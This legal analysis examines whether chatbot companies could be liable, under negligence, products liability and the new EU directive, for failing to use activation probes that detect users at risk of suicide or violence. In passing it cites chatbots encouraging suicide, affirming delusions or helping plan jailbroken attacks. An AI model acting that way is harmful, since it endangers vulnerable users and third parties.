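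Failing to build a monitor could also support punitive damages, even though it is weak evidence of willful blindness. The company might have known from surveys or complaints that many users were in danger and decided that protecting them wasn't worth an engineer's time. But a company that was short of staff and had other reasonable safeguards would usually have a good defense, especially since California requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages.

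Awareness of a danger can be hard to prove when a technology's failures are unfamiliar. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the distracted backup driver, as Just Security recounts. Criminal recklessness is harder to prove than conscious disregard in a civil suit, but both require that somebody recognized the danger. The results of a pilot would be far better evidence of that recognition than a general warning that chatbots can make mistakes.

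A company might also say that it did not think the law required it to monitor anyone. Cox Communications (2025) made a related argument to the Supreme Court about the higher damages for willful copyright infringement. It argued that a defendant should face them only if it knew its own conduct was illegal, or recklessly disregarded a high risk that it was, and that knowing its customers were breaking the law was not enough. The Court ruled for Cox on other grounds and didn't decide the point. The argument seems weaker under California's punitive damages statute, which refers to disregard of people's rights or safety, so a company could be liable for ignoring a known danger even if it was unsure of its legal duties.

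### Whether the doctrine should reach activations

The argument for applying willful blindness to activations starts from the doctrine's traditional justification, that people who shield themselves from the truth are as culpable as those who know it. A company with a tested probe is in an unusually good position to learn the truth. Its own computers have already produced the activations, so it doesn't have to search anyone else's records, as Pentalpha's lawyer had to. If it could avoid knowledge merely by not running the probe, which takes little computation, it would be better off than a company that looked and then failed to act.

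Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in the fryer case, thought judges should not make this substitution at all. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that courts should not replace a legislature's requirement of knowledge with something they consider equally bad. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, because culpability may depend on a person's reasons for remaining blind. His example was a lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying on the witness stand. A chatbot company might also have a respectable reason, such as a promise not to infer its users' mental health from their conversations.

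Kennedy's alternative was to let juries infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, including attempts to avoid confirmation. He pointed out that the law often lets a judgment of probability count as knowledge. On this view, a reviewer who saw an 89% flag and refused to open the conversation might have known that the user was in danger. The family could win without the doctrine, but only if an employee had seen the flag.

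Raw activations fit the doctrine poorly. Alito described it as applying to people who shield themselves from "clear evidence of critical facts", and activations are not clear evidence of anything until someone has built a reliable probe. If declining to interpret them were enough to count as knowledge, the test would be hard to tell apart from negligence. As with corporate knowledge, the better place to draw the line is at a probe the company has already tested. A company that refuses to run such a probe may be deliberately avoiding knowledge, which is usually not true of a company that never trained one.

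Even then, the doctrine helps least in the cases where probes are most useful. If a user's sister writes to the company to say that he is planning to kill himself, the company has reason to believe it and can read his conversation. Refusing to do so might be willful blindness, but reading the activations would add little. Probes are most useful for finding users whom nobody suspects and text filters miss, and a company that has never had reason to notice a particular person can't believe that person is probably in danger.

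## Negligence and the cost of looking

To win a negligence suit, the family must prove four things: that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that this carelessness caused the death, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. They don't need to show that anyone at the company suspected this user was in danger. A harm signal can affect the first three elements. It matters most to the second, whether the company was careful enough, where the court weighs the burden of looking for the signal against the good that looking would have done.

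### Duty and the black-box defense

A judge decides whether there was a duty, and in most states the decision depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reports that courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless there is a compelling reason against one, and courts in New York look closely at the facts of each case. The New York approach is the riskiest for the family, because a judge may end the case early, perhaps before the family has seen the company's logs.

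The company would struggle to call self-harm unforeseeable in any of these states, because it has measured its traffic and knows that about 100 users a day are planning it. It might argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the chatbot would say to this particular user, because nobody fully understands how a large model produces its replies.

Abungu answers that the company chose to build a product it doesn't understand. Engineers always leave some questions out of a design. Someone designing a coffee machine, for example, ignores where the beans come from. In Abungu's view, AI developers leave out how their systems can be explained. They choose complex networks over decision trees or rule-based systems, whose workings people can follow, because the networks perform better. Abungu argues that developers who make this choice shouldn't escape liability because the results are unpredictable.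 Abungu wants courts to recognize a duty whenever the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous AI agent injures someone, even if nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Juries would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

The proposal covers only agents that carry out tasks with little or no supervision, but the reasoning would extend easily to chatbots. The weak point is the claim about alternatives, because no decision tree can hold a conversation, so the developer's real choice was between an opaque chatbot and no chatbot. Probes are a better example of the kind of choice Abungu has in mind. A developer can't make the whole model transparent, but it can use a probe to read one useful fact from it with little effort. If it declines to, it can't very well blame the model's opacity for not knowing that fact.

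Developers may not rely on this defense much. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, found no case in which a developer had answered a complaint about dangerous model behavior by saying that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan thinks claiming impossibility would backfire, because a jury could decide that the company should not have released a model it couldn't control, and might add punitive damages.

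### What the developer would have learned by testing

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that how foreseeable an AI harm is depends largely on how diligently the developer has looked for it. Ordinary people can't anticipate AI failures the way they anticipate each other's mistakes. For example, one image classifier learned to recognize wolves by the snow behind them, and a Claude model in charge of an office vending machine stocked it with tungsten cubes. Developers could find many such failures by testing, but they have little incentive to look, so the harms remain hard to foresee. Rane proposes that courts presume AI behavior is unpredictable and put the burden on developers to rebut that presumption by publishing thorough tests and letting independent groups run their own.

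Rane overstates the secrecy in claiming that the makers of the main closed models publish no analyses of how their systems could go wrong. OpenAI, for example, has published estimates of suicidal conversations. The paradox is also less serious in negligence than in claims that require actual knowledge. *Operational Agency* points out that in products liability, courts already hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert and assume a seller knows what reasonable testing would have revealed. A company therefore gains little by refusing to test. But somebody still has to decide how much testing was reasonable, which is a question about carelessness.

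*Operational Agency* would also treat the risk scores that an AI system generates as constructive knowledge, so a developer whose own logs contained a warning could not call the harm unforeseeable. This argument is persuasive when the developer saw the warning and ignored it. It is still fairly persuasive when nobody read the warning, provided the court also hears how often such warnings were right. It doesn't work when the developer never built a monitor, because activations aren't a risk score until someone has trained a probe to interpret them.

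An expert witness could train a probe after the death, but this risks hindsight bias. Abungu notes that courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time. The family would need to show that a competent team could have built a similar probe before the death, with the data and methods then available.

### When the user threatens someone else

Suppose the user had been planning to kill another person. American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he meant to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended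 victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court decided only that the victim's parents could pursue their claim, although Rane writes that it held the providers liable.

The words "should have" could help a plaintiff who relies on a signal the developer never read, but the duty arose from the relationship between therapist and patient. A general-purpose chatbot isn't a therapist, and no profession has set standards for what its operator should notice. A company that marketed its chatbot as a counselor would have a weaker defense.

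California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If courts applied that limit to chatbots, a user's explicit threat might create a duty, but a probe's flag on an ambiguous conversation would not. The limit seems sensible when most of the probe's flags are wrong, since a duty to act on every flag would mean reporting many innocent people to the police.

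A victim may not need *Tarasoff* if the chatbot helped plan the attack, because the claim would concern the company's own product and conduct rather than a failure to rescue.

### The Hand formula

Juries usually decide whether a defendant was careless, and they get little guidance. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. Judges and lawyers often use a more formal test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

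A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sunk while the man employed to look after it was ashore. Had he been aboard, he would have noticed the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. Hand compared the burden of taking a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). Leaving the precaution out is careless if:

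B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would avert. The table shows this comparison for the chatbot company's two-stage monitor. The example began with one death among the 100 users in danger on a single day. One death every day would mean 365 a year, so the calculation uses a much lower rate.

| Step | Assumption | Yearly result |
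|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 a day | 36,500 |
| Deaths without monitoring | 1 in 10,000 of those conversations | 3.65 |
| Deaths among users the monitor catches | 81% | about 3.0 |
| Deaths prevented | One-fifth of those | about 0.6 |
| Loss averted | $13 million per life | about $7.7 million |
| Cost of monitoring | $2 million for engineering, plus $10 to review each of 91 flags a day | about $2.3 million |

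Federal agencies use a figure of roughly thirteen million dollars when they weigh the costs of safety rules. The other figures are invented. On these assumptions, the monitor prevents harm worth more than three times its cost, and the company was careless not to have it.

A company with one-hundredth of the traffic would avert only about $77,000 of loss a year. It would have fewer flags to review but would still need the engineers, so monitoring would cost about 26 times what it saved. Monitoring breaks even at around 270,000 conversations a day. A smaller company might still have a duty to monitor if it could buy harm scores cheaply from the developer of its model, since most of the $2 million goes to building a monitoring system from scratch.

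The result is also sensitive to the other assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Loss averted per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.7 million | $2.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 harmful conversations ends in death | $0.8 million | $2.3 million |
| A response prevents one death in 20 instead of one in five | $1.9 million | $2.3 million |
| A text filter already finds two-thirds of the users the monitor catches | $2.6 million | $2.3 million |
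| Each false flag costs the user $500 | $7.7 million | $4.2 million |

The share of deaths prevented is probably the hardest figure to defend. Researchers have measured how well probes detect harmful text, but this provides little evidence about whether detection saves lives. The benefits of monitoring cover its cost here only if a response prevents at least 6% of the deaths among users it reaches. However, the calculation leaves out nonfatal injuries, which would add to the benefit.

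The $500 represents the distress of an innocent user when a stranger reads their private conversation or the police come to their door. Ten false flags a day add about $1.8 million a year. If both stages of the monitor reacted to the same alarming words and left 200 false flags a day, they would add $36.5 million a year, far more than the monitor saves. The company could reduce the harm by showing flagged users a crisis line number instead of calling anyone, but this would probably also prevent fewer deaths.

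Privacy is harder to price. The company handles 365 million conversations a year, so if the loss of privacy cost users an average of one and a half cents per conversation, the whole surplus would disappear. For most users, it is fair to reply that the model processes every message anyway and that a probe reveals nothing to anybody until it produces a flag. That reply is less convincing for people who would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew about the monitor, and they may include some of the users it is meant to find.

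A probe can help estimate how many conversations are dangerous, but not how many end in death or how many deaths a response would prevent. The result of Hand's formula depends heavily on both of those numbers. *Operational Agency* is therefore too optimistic about harm signals when it suggests that an AI system's own predictions can supply the formula's probability and loss.

Some scholars reject this kind of weighing. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu draws on, argues that tort law should require people to avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can instead of trading it against savings elsewhere. Jurors may well agree. A company that wrote this calculation down and then decided against monitoring could have to explain the calculation in court, as Ford had to explain its cost-benefit analyses for the Pinto.

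### Radios on tugboats

A company that never built a monitor will probably point out that most competitors haven't either. Hand dealt with this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, though some captains carried their own.

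Hand held the tugs unseaworthy anyway, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. He added that where only some owners had radios, a court could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

Custom can also help a plaintiff. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when the ordinary glass in his shower door broke, and he offered evidence that landlords commonly installed shatterproof glass. New York's highest court treated the practice as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of what was reasonable.

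The family would have some evidence of this kind. Anthropic and Google use probes to screen traffic, OpenAI uses them to monitor its own models, and Reflection AI has built one. This is the practice of a few well-funded developers, not an industry custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it may be enough that some companies thought probes worth having.

The bigger problem is that none of these customer-facing probes is designed to detect self-harm. Developers could reuse the engineering, and its low cost helps the family on the burden side of Hand's formula, but accuracy on hacking or weapons is weak evidence of how well a self-harm probe would work. The response would also have to differ, because a company can deal with a suspected hacker by blocking the reply, but blocking a suicidal user's conversation could make things worse.

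A closer precedent may be self-harm monitoring that doesn't use activations. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that gives a user information that helps him kill himself, after the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now have such safeguards, and thinks courts should perhaps set a high bar for these claims but should not rule them out. By this standard, a company with no self-harm monitoring would look careless. A company with a good text filter might not, and the user's family would have to show that a probe would have found enough additional users in distress to be worth its cost.

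*Operational Agency* argues that an AI developer is in a weaker position than the tug owner because the developer ignores risk signals it already has, while the tug owner had no means of knowing about the storm. That is true of a company with a working monitor, but a company that never built one is more like the tug owner. It arguably has a better excuse, because it would have had to train its own monitor, whereas the storm forecasts were already being broadcast in plain English.

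### Whether reading the signal would have saved the user

If the jury decides that the company should have been monitoring, the family must still show that monitoring would probably have prevented this death. The figures that helped them prove carelessness weaken their case on this point. The monitor catches 81% of users in danger, and a response prevents a fifth of the deaths among those it catches. Monitoring would therefore have had about a 16% chance of preventing this death, and the family ordinarily has to show more than 50%. Even if an expert proved that both stages would have flagged the conversation, the chance would rise only to 20%.

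So a precaution can be well worth taking even though no family could prove from averages alone that it would have saved their relative. The family needs evidence about the user himself, such as that he had followed the chatbot's advice to call a friend on an earlier bad night, or that several days passed between the first flag and his death.

Their case is easier if the chatbot contributed to the harm. If it gave the user instructions after the point when a probe would have raised a flag, the company could have blocked that reply without reaching or persuading anyone. The two sides would then dispute whether the user would have died even without the instructions.

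Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation, and Ramakrishnan expects them to do so for AI. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, even though nobody could show that a search would have found him alive.

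The closest comparison is *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), another of Ramakrishnan's examples. A father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court put the burden on the hotel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a safety precaution.

Two differences make *Haft* less useful to the family. A statute required the hotel to provide a lifeguard or post a warning that there was none, but no known statute requires companies to read activations. The chatbot conversation also survives, along with the means to recompute its activations, so the company's failure to monitor led to a much smaller loss of evidence than the lack of a lifeguard did. Still, nobody can know how the user would have responded to an offer of help, and the family could fairly argue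 that this is unknown only because the company never made one.

Ramakrishnan observes that courts are usually more lenient about causation when the carelessness is clear. An ignored signal may therefore help the family show that the company was careless and also make the court more willing to let a jury infer causation. The court would have less reason to be lenient about causation if the company had made a debatable decision not to build a probe.

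The death must also be the kind of harm whose risk made the company's conduct careless. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions for hospitals, jails and others responsible for preventing it. A company that built a monitor to find suicidal users would have trouble arguing that suicide was outside the risks it should have guarded against.

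The signal adds almost nothing to the proof of harm, since nobody disputes that the user died. It might matter more if the law covered other injuries. For instance, negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses, so someone defrauded by a chatbot may have no claim even if the activations clearly revealed the deception. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover some of these losses.

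### Letting the malfunction speak for itself

Ramakrishnan also proposes a change that would make internal signals less important. Under it, egregious behavior by a model, such as encouraging a user to kill himself or agreeing with a psychotic user's delusions, would alone be enough evidence of carelessness for the case to reach a jury. The family wouldn't need an expert on probes, or any other proof of what the developer did wrong. They would still have to prove causation, and the jury could still side with the company.

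The idea resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been negligent. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction for AI: conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety.

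One practical argument for the proposal is that it would spare families some of the trouble of finding an expert witness, and they would not have to prove which safeguard the company should have used. Many of the outside experts who understand frontier models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access, so a family may struggle to find one who will testify.

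A single terrible reply from a chatbot is weaker evidence of negligence than a malfunction in most other products, because chatbots have so many conversations. If the company in the example were very careful and reduced egregious replies to one in ten million conversations, it would still produce about 36 a year. Ramakrishnan's rule can accommodate this, since the company could show the jury its error rate, although jurors who have just read the reply may give that rate little weight.

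Harm signals would then enter the case mainly as part of the defense. A company with a well-run monitor would offer it as proof of reasonable care, and the family would respond with any flags the company had ignored. The family would have good reason to look for those flags even if the law didn't require it, because evidence of conscious disregard can lead to punitive damages.

The proposal would not help a family whose relative received a polite, accurate answer to a question about medication doses. The chatbot would not have malfunctioned in Ramakrishnan's sense, since a pharmacist might give a nurse the same answer. The family would have to prove ordinary negligence, and the harm signal might be their only evidence that the company could have distinguished this user from a nurse.

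## Products liability and the monitor as a safer design

A family that can't prove carelessness could argue that the chatbot itself was defective because it lacked a monitor, much as a power saw might be defective without a blade guard. Products liability sometimes lets an injured person win even if the maker took every reasonable precaution, because the dispute is over the product rather than what anyone at the company knew.

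### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts developed products liability for physical goods and have usually refused to extend it to ideas, words and images. In 1990, a federal appeals court declined to apply strict liability to the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons, ruling against a mother who blamed the game for her son's suicide.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the first major ruling on chatbots. A mother sued the maker of Character A.I., an app for talking with fictional characters, after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service, but a federal trial judge in Florida treated it as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible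 only because of such design choices. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the app was defective.

A missing probe looks like a missing age check. The company could argue that a probe only reacts to words, so the family is complaining about content. That would be a good argument if the family wanted the probe to block replies for what they said. It is weaker if the probe would have detected the user's distress and offered help, because there might have been nothing wrong with the chatbot's replies.

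The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that it contributed technology and helped build its models into the app. A developer that supplies a model to another company may therefore face product claims too. This matters for probes because the developer is often the only company that can attach one.

Other courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, and Ramakrishnan describes the question as unsettled. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product, and a federal judge in California allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms. A California state judge ruled in 2023 that such platforms are not products, but let negligence claims proceed. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a New York trial court refused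 to dismiss product claims over the design of ByteDance's algorithms. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, *Garcia* confirms that courts are extending their reasoning about social media to chatbots. Eric Goldman is more skeptical, and warns in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early rulings like *Garcia* may give plaintiffs false hope.

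Even if the chatbot is a product, its monitor may not be part of it. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate model that reviews the output of all of a developer's models but never sends anything back to them, and thinks it would be strained to call that model part of a product the company has sold. It is much easier to call a probe part of the chatbot if it can stop a reply partway through, as Anthropic's can. A probe that only logs scores for staff to read is closer to Ramakrishnan's example.

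### The same chatbot with a probe attached

Many states use the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The family's alternative would be the same chatbot with an added probe whose flags trigger an automatic response.

California's version favors plaintiffs more. Under the standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the family must show that the company made the chatbot, that the user was harmed and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The company then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Because the company has the burden of proof on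 benefits and risks, expert disagreement about how well probes detect self-harm would hurt the company in California, while in most other states it would hurt the family.

| What the jury weighs | The family's evidence | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Other developers already run probes | Those probes look for hacking or weapons, not self-harm |
| Cost | The model has already computed the activations | Engineers and reviewers cost more than the probe |
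| Performance | The probe finds users whom text filters miss | Its accuracy falls on unfamiliar conversations |
| Effect on other users | A flag can trigger a mild response | Most flags are false, and users value their privacy |

As in a negligence case, the probe must have been possible at the time, but the relevant time is when the company released the version the user talked to. The study of self-harm in social media posts appeared in 2026, so it is poor evidence that a probe was possible for a chatbot released in 2024. But companies replace their models often, and if the user talked to a newer version, the family can cite more recent research.

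In the negligence example, monitoring cost roughly six-tenths of a cent per conversation, which looks small. The company would do better to argue that its text filter already finds most of the users a probe would catch than to object to the cost.

The effect on other users depends mostly on what the chatbot does after the probe flags a conversation. If it showed a crisis line number each time the probe flagged someone wrongly, about one conversation in a thousand would contain a message that the user didn't need. If it ended those conversations instead, about 1,000 people a day would lose their answers. The family's lawyers can choose which design to propose and will probably pick the crisis line message, although it is harder to show that omitting the message was a substantial factor in the death.

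The alternative design could be a model trained with Chua and colleagues' method, which makes the model more likely to refuse when its harm signal appears and doesn't require monitoring anyone. A victim of an attack planned with a jailbroken chatbot's help may do better to propose this design, because it changes the product itself and avoids the dispute over privacy. It would do little to help a user in despair whose questions all looked innocent.

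### What ordinary users expect

Courts in some states ask instead, or in addition, whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under this test, the company's knowledge and its ability to read activations hardly matter. Most people would expect a chatbot not to encourage a suicidal user to die. If it did, the family could base its claim on the reply alone.

The consumer expectations test is less helpful to a plaintiff if the chatbot gave a polite, accurate answer about medication doses. Few users would expect it to infer from an ordinary question that somebody was in danger, unless the company had advertised that it could. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court also limited the test to cases where users' everyday experience is enough to judge the design without experts, which would rarely be true of arguments about probes.

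Strangers harmed by a product's user may fare even worse. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which victims of a bombing sued the maker of the fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because they couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that helps an attacker has met its user's expectations.

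### Warnings and the duty to test

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger, and the maker's knowledge matters here too. In the classic case, *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer. The Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, upheld a verdict against the manufacturers. The court held them to the knowledge of an expert, so they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products, doing more research where the danger was greater.

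Activations add little to most warnings, because warnings usually describe risks to users in general. The chatbot company already knows that some of its users are in danger, so it can warn users and parents without a probe.

Probes could add more to testing. Before releasing a model, a developer could run a probe over test conversations to find harmful requests that the model answers even though its activations mark them as harmful. Since Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper, an expert would have known that such cases exist. The test is cheap and uses no customers' private messages, so under *Borel* it seems reasonable to require it for a chatbot with millions of users. The developer would still need to check the results, because Mishra and colleagues found that few of the "answers" they audited gave any harmful help.

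Not every internal measurement counts as expert knowledge. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a model's shift from sound legal analysis to invented cases is foreseeable because it happens when an internal quantity crosses a calculable threshold. But they studied a single simplified attention head, one of many components in a real model. A developer could fairly reply that the calculation doesn't yet predict when its own product will fail.

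The family must also show that a warning would have changed what happened. In *Garcia* the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, and the judge allowed the claim to proceed. An adult who lived alone and was already in despair is less likely to have acted on a general warning.

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of products liability requires a seller to give a warning after a sale if a reasonable seller would do so. The relevant factors include whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, and whether it can identify and reach the people it would warn. A saw manufacturer often doesn't know who owns its saws, but a chatbot company can message a specific user within seconds. If a flag holds up under a second check, the company might therefore need to warn that user.

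It is less clear that a seller must look for new dangers. Courts have traditionally imposed a continuing duty to test and monitor on makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, but have been reluctant to extend it to other sellers. A plaintiff can therefore more easily challenge the lack of a monitor as a flaw in the original design than as a failure to watch the product after sale.

### The new European directive

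The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but a major update can make an old chatbot a new product if the update creates or increases a hazard in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee.

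The European Union's directive does not treat information as a product, so a company might argue, as in *Garcia*, that a harmful reply is only information. The family could respond by citing the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the directive. These exclude the content of files such as e-books, but they also say that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm it causes.

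A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, taking into account foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. An otherwise defective product is still defective even if it carries warnings. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the family can't prove a defect just by showing that a rival chatbot, or a later version of the same one, has a probe.

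Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This is a significant change in countries without American-style discovery, which requires each side to hand over documents before trial. The evidence would include existing flags, threshold settings and the results of any pilot. The company may also have to compile new documents from existing material, though it is unclear whether that extends to running a probe on an old conversation. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would rule out a dump of raw activations, since even the small Gemma model from the self-harm study computes about 87,000 activations for each token.

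The directive also lets courts presume some of what the family would otherwise have to prove.

| What the court presumes | When it does so | A chatbot example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds the results of a pilot |
| Defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | It lacks logs that the law requires |
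| Defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | It urges a user to kill himself |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | It gives dangerous instructions and a user follows them |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, but the defect or causal link is likely | Nobody can trace a reply through the model |

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* notes that nobody yet knows how serious a failure to disclose must be before a court presumes a defect.

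Under the last presumption, the family might not need an expert on activations, because the recitals do not require claimants to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. The company, rather than the family, might then introduce a probe to show that the activations contained no sign of danger. The family would still have to show that the causal link was likely. In the earlier example, monitoring would have had at most a 20% chance of preventing the death, which would probably be too low even under this easier standard.

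### A defect that nobody could discover

A manufacturer escapes liability under the directive if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew, so a company does not strengthen its defence by declining to read its model's activations.

Courts may also consider knowledge that emerges after launch. The article refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", while the matching recital mentions only the period of control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so courts may judge a chatbot released in 2027 partly by research from 2029. A company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if the cause was software under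 its control or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety.

Suppose a model's defect is a tendency to answer certain disguised requests for dangerous instructions. If a published method can find that tendency in the model's activations, the company will struggle to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. The company could cite evidence that probes often learn to detect trigger words rather than harm, but doubts about a method's accuracy don't show that it would have missed the defect.

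Readable activations weaken this defense only in a fairly narrow set of cases. If testers could have found the same tendency by prompting the model and reading its replies, the defense would have failed anyway. If the alleged defect is the absence of a monitor, the company already knew it had none, and the dispute would be about whether the public is entitled to expect one.

The defense may not be available in some countries. Member states can keep existing rules that deny it, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products if the new rules serve the public interest and are proportionate.

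Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and some will be late. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reported the first adoption around the start of the year. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many states were making little progress in June and that national versions were beginning to differ. Germany's new law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A directive binds governments rather than private companies, so an Austrian family would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

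The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules.

### Bills in the United States

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle by statute whether AI systems are products. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for negligent design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The negligent design and defective condition claims would be the most relevant to harm signals.

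To establish negligent design, the family would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk. They would not need to prove this if the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill defines design to include training, testing and auditing, as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a failure to test activations could count as a design flaw.

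Liability for a dangerous condition is strict, so the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The bill requires proof of an alternative design only in its provisions on negligent design, so a plaintiff apparently wouldn't need that proof for this claim. A court would have to decide what makes a chatbot unreasonably dangerous, because the bill doesn't define the phrase. For warnings, the bill roughly follows *Borel*, basing liability on what the developer knew or should have foreseen given the science of the time.

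The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) objects that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths even though no court had yet decided who was liable. This criticism is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the bill's rules are sensible.

PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists the bill as introduced on 29 September 2025 and in the Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. States could also adopt similar rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would also make developers liable for defective design and inadequate warnings.

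### Whether strict liability makes knowledge unnecessary

Strict liability is attractive because it would spare courts many of the hardest questions about harm signals. The family would not need to find out who saw a flag or what that person believed, and the company could not avoid paying compensation by keeping its staff ignorant.

In practice, most strict products liability claims are less strict than the name suggests. The risk-utility test weighs much the same factors as the Hand formula, and a failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company should have known. What the company knew would also matter for punitive damages. A legislature could make that knowledge nearly irrelevant only by holding the company liable for every injury its chatbot caused, even if the chatbot was not defective. Ramakrishnan opposes such a rule, partly because AI also produces large benefits for people other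 than its developers, and negligence law can better take those benefits into account.

Ramakrishnan has doubts about calling AI a product, first because products liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes. It wouldn't apply if thieves stole a model from a developer's servers or if a model caused harm while the developer was using it internally. Neither gap affects the family, whose relative used a chatbot that the company offered to the public.

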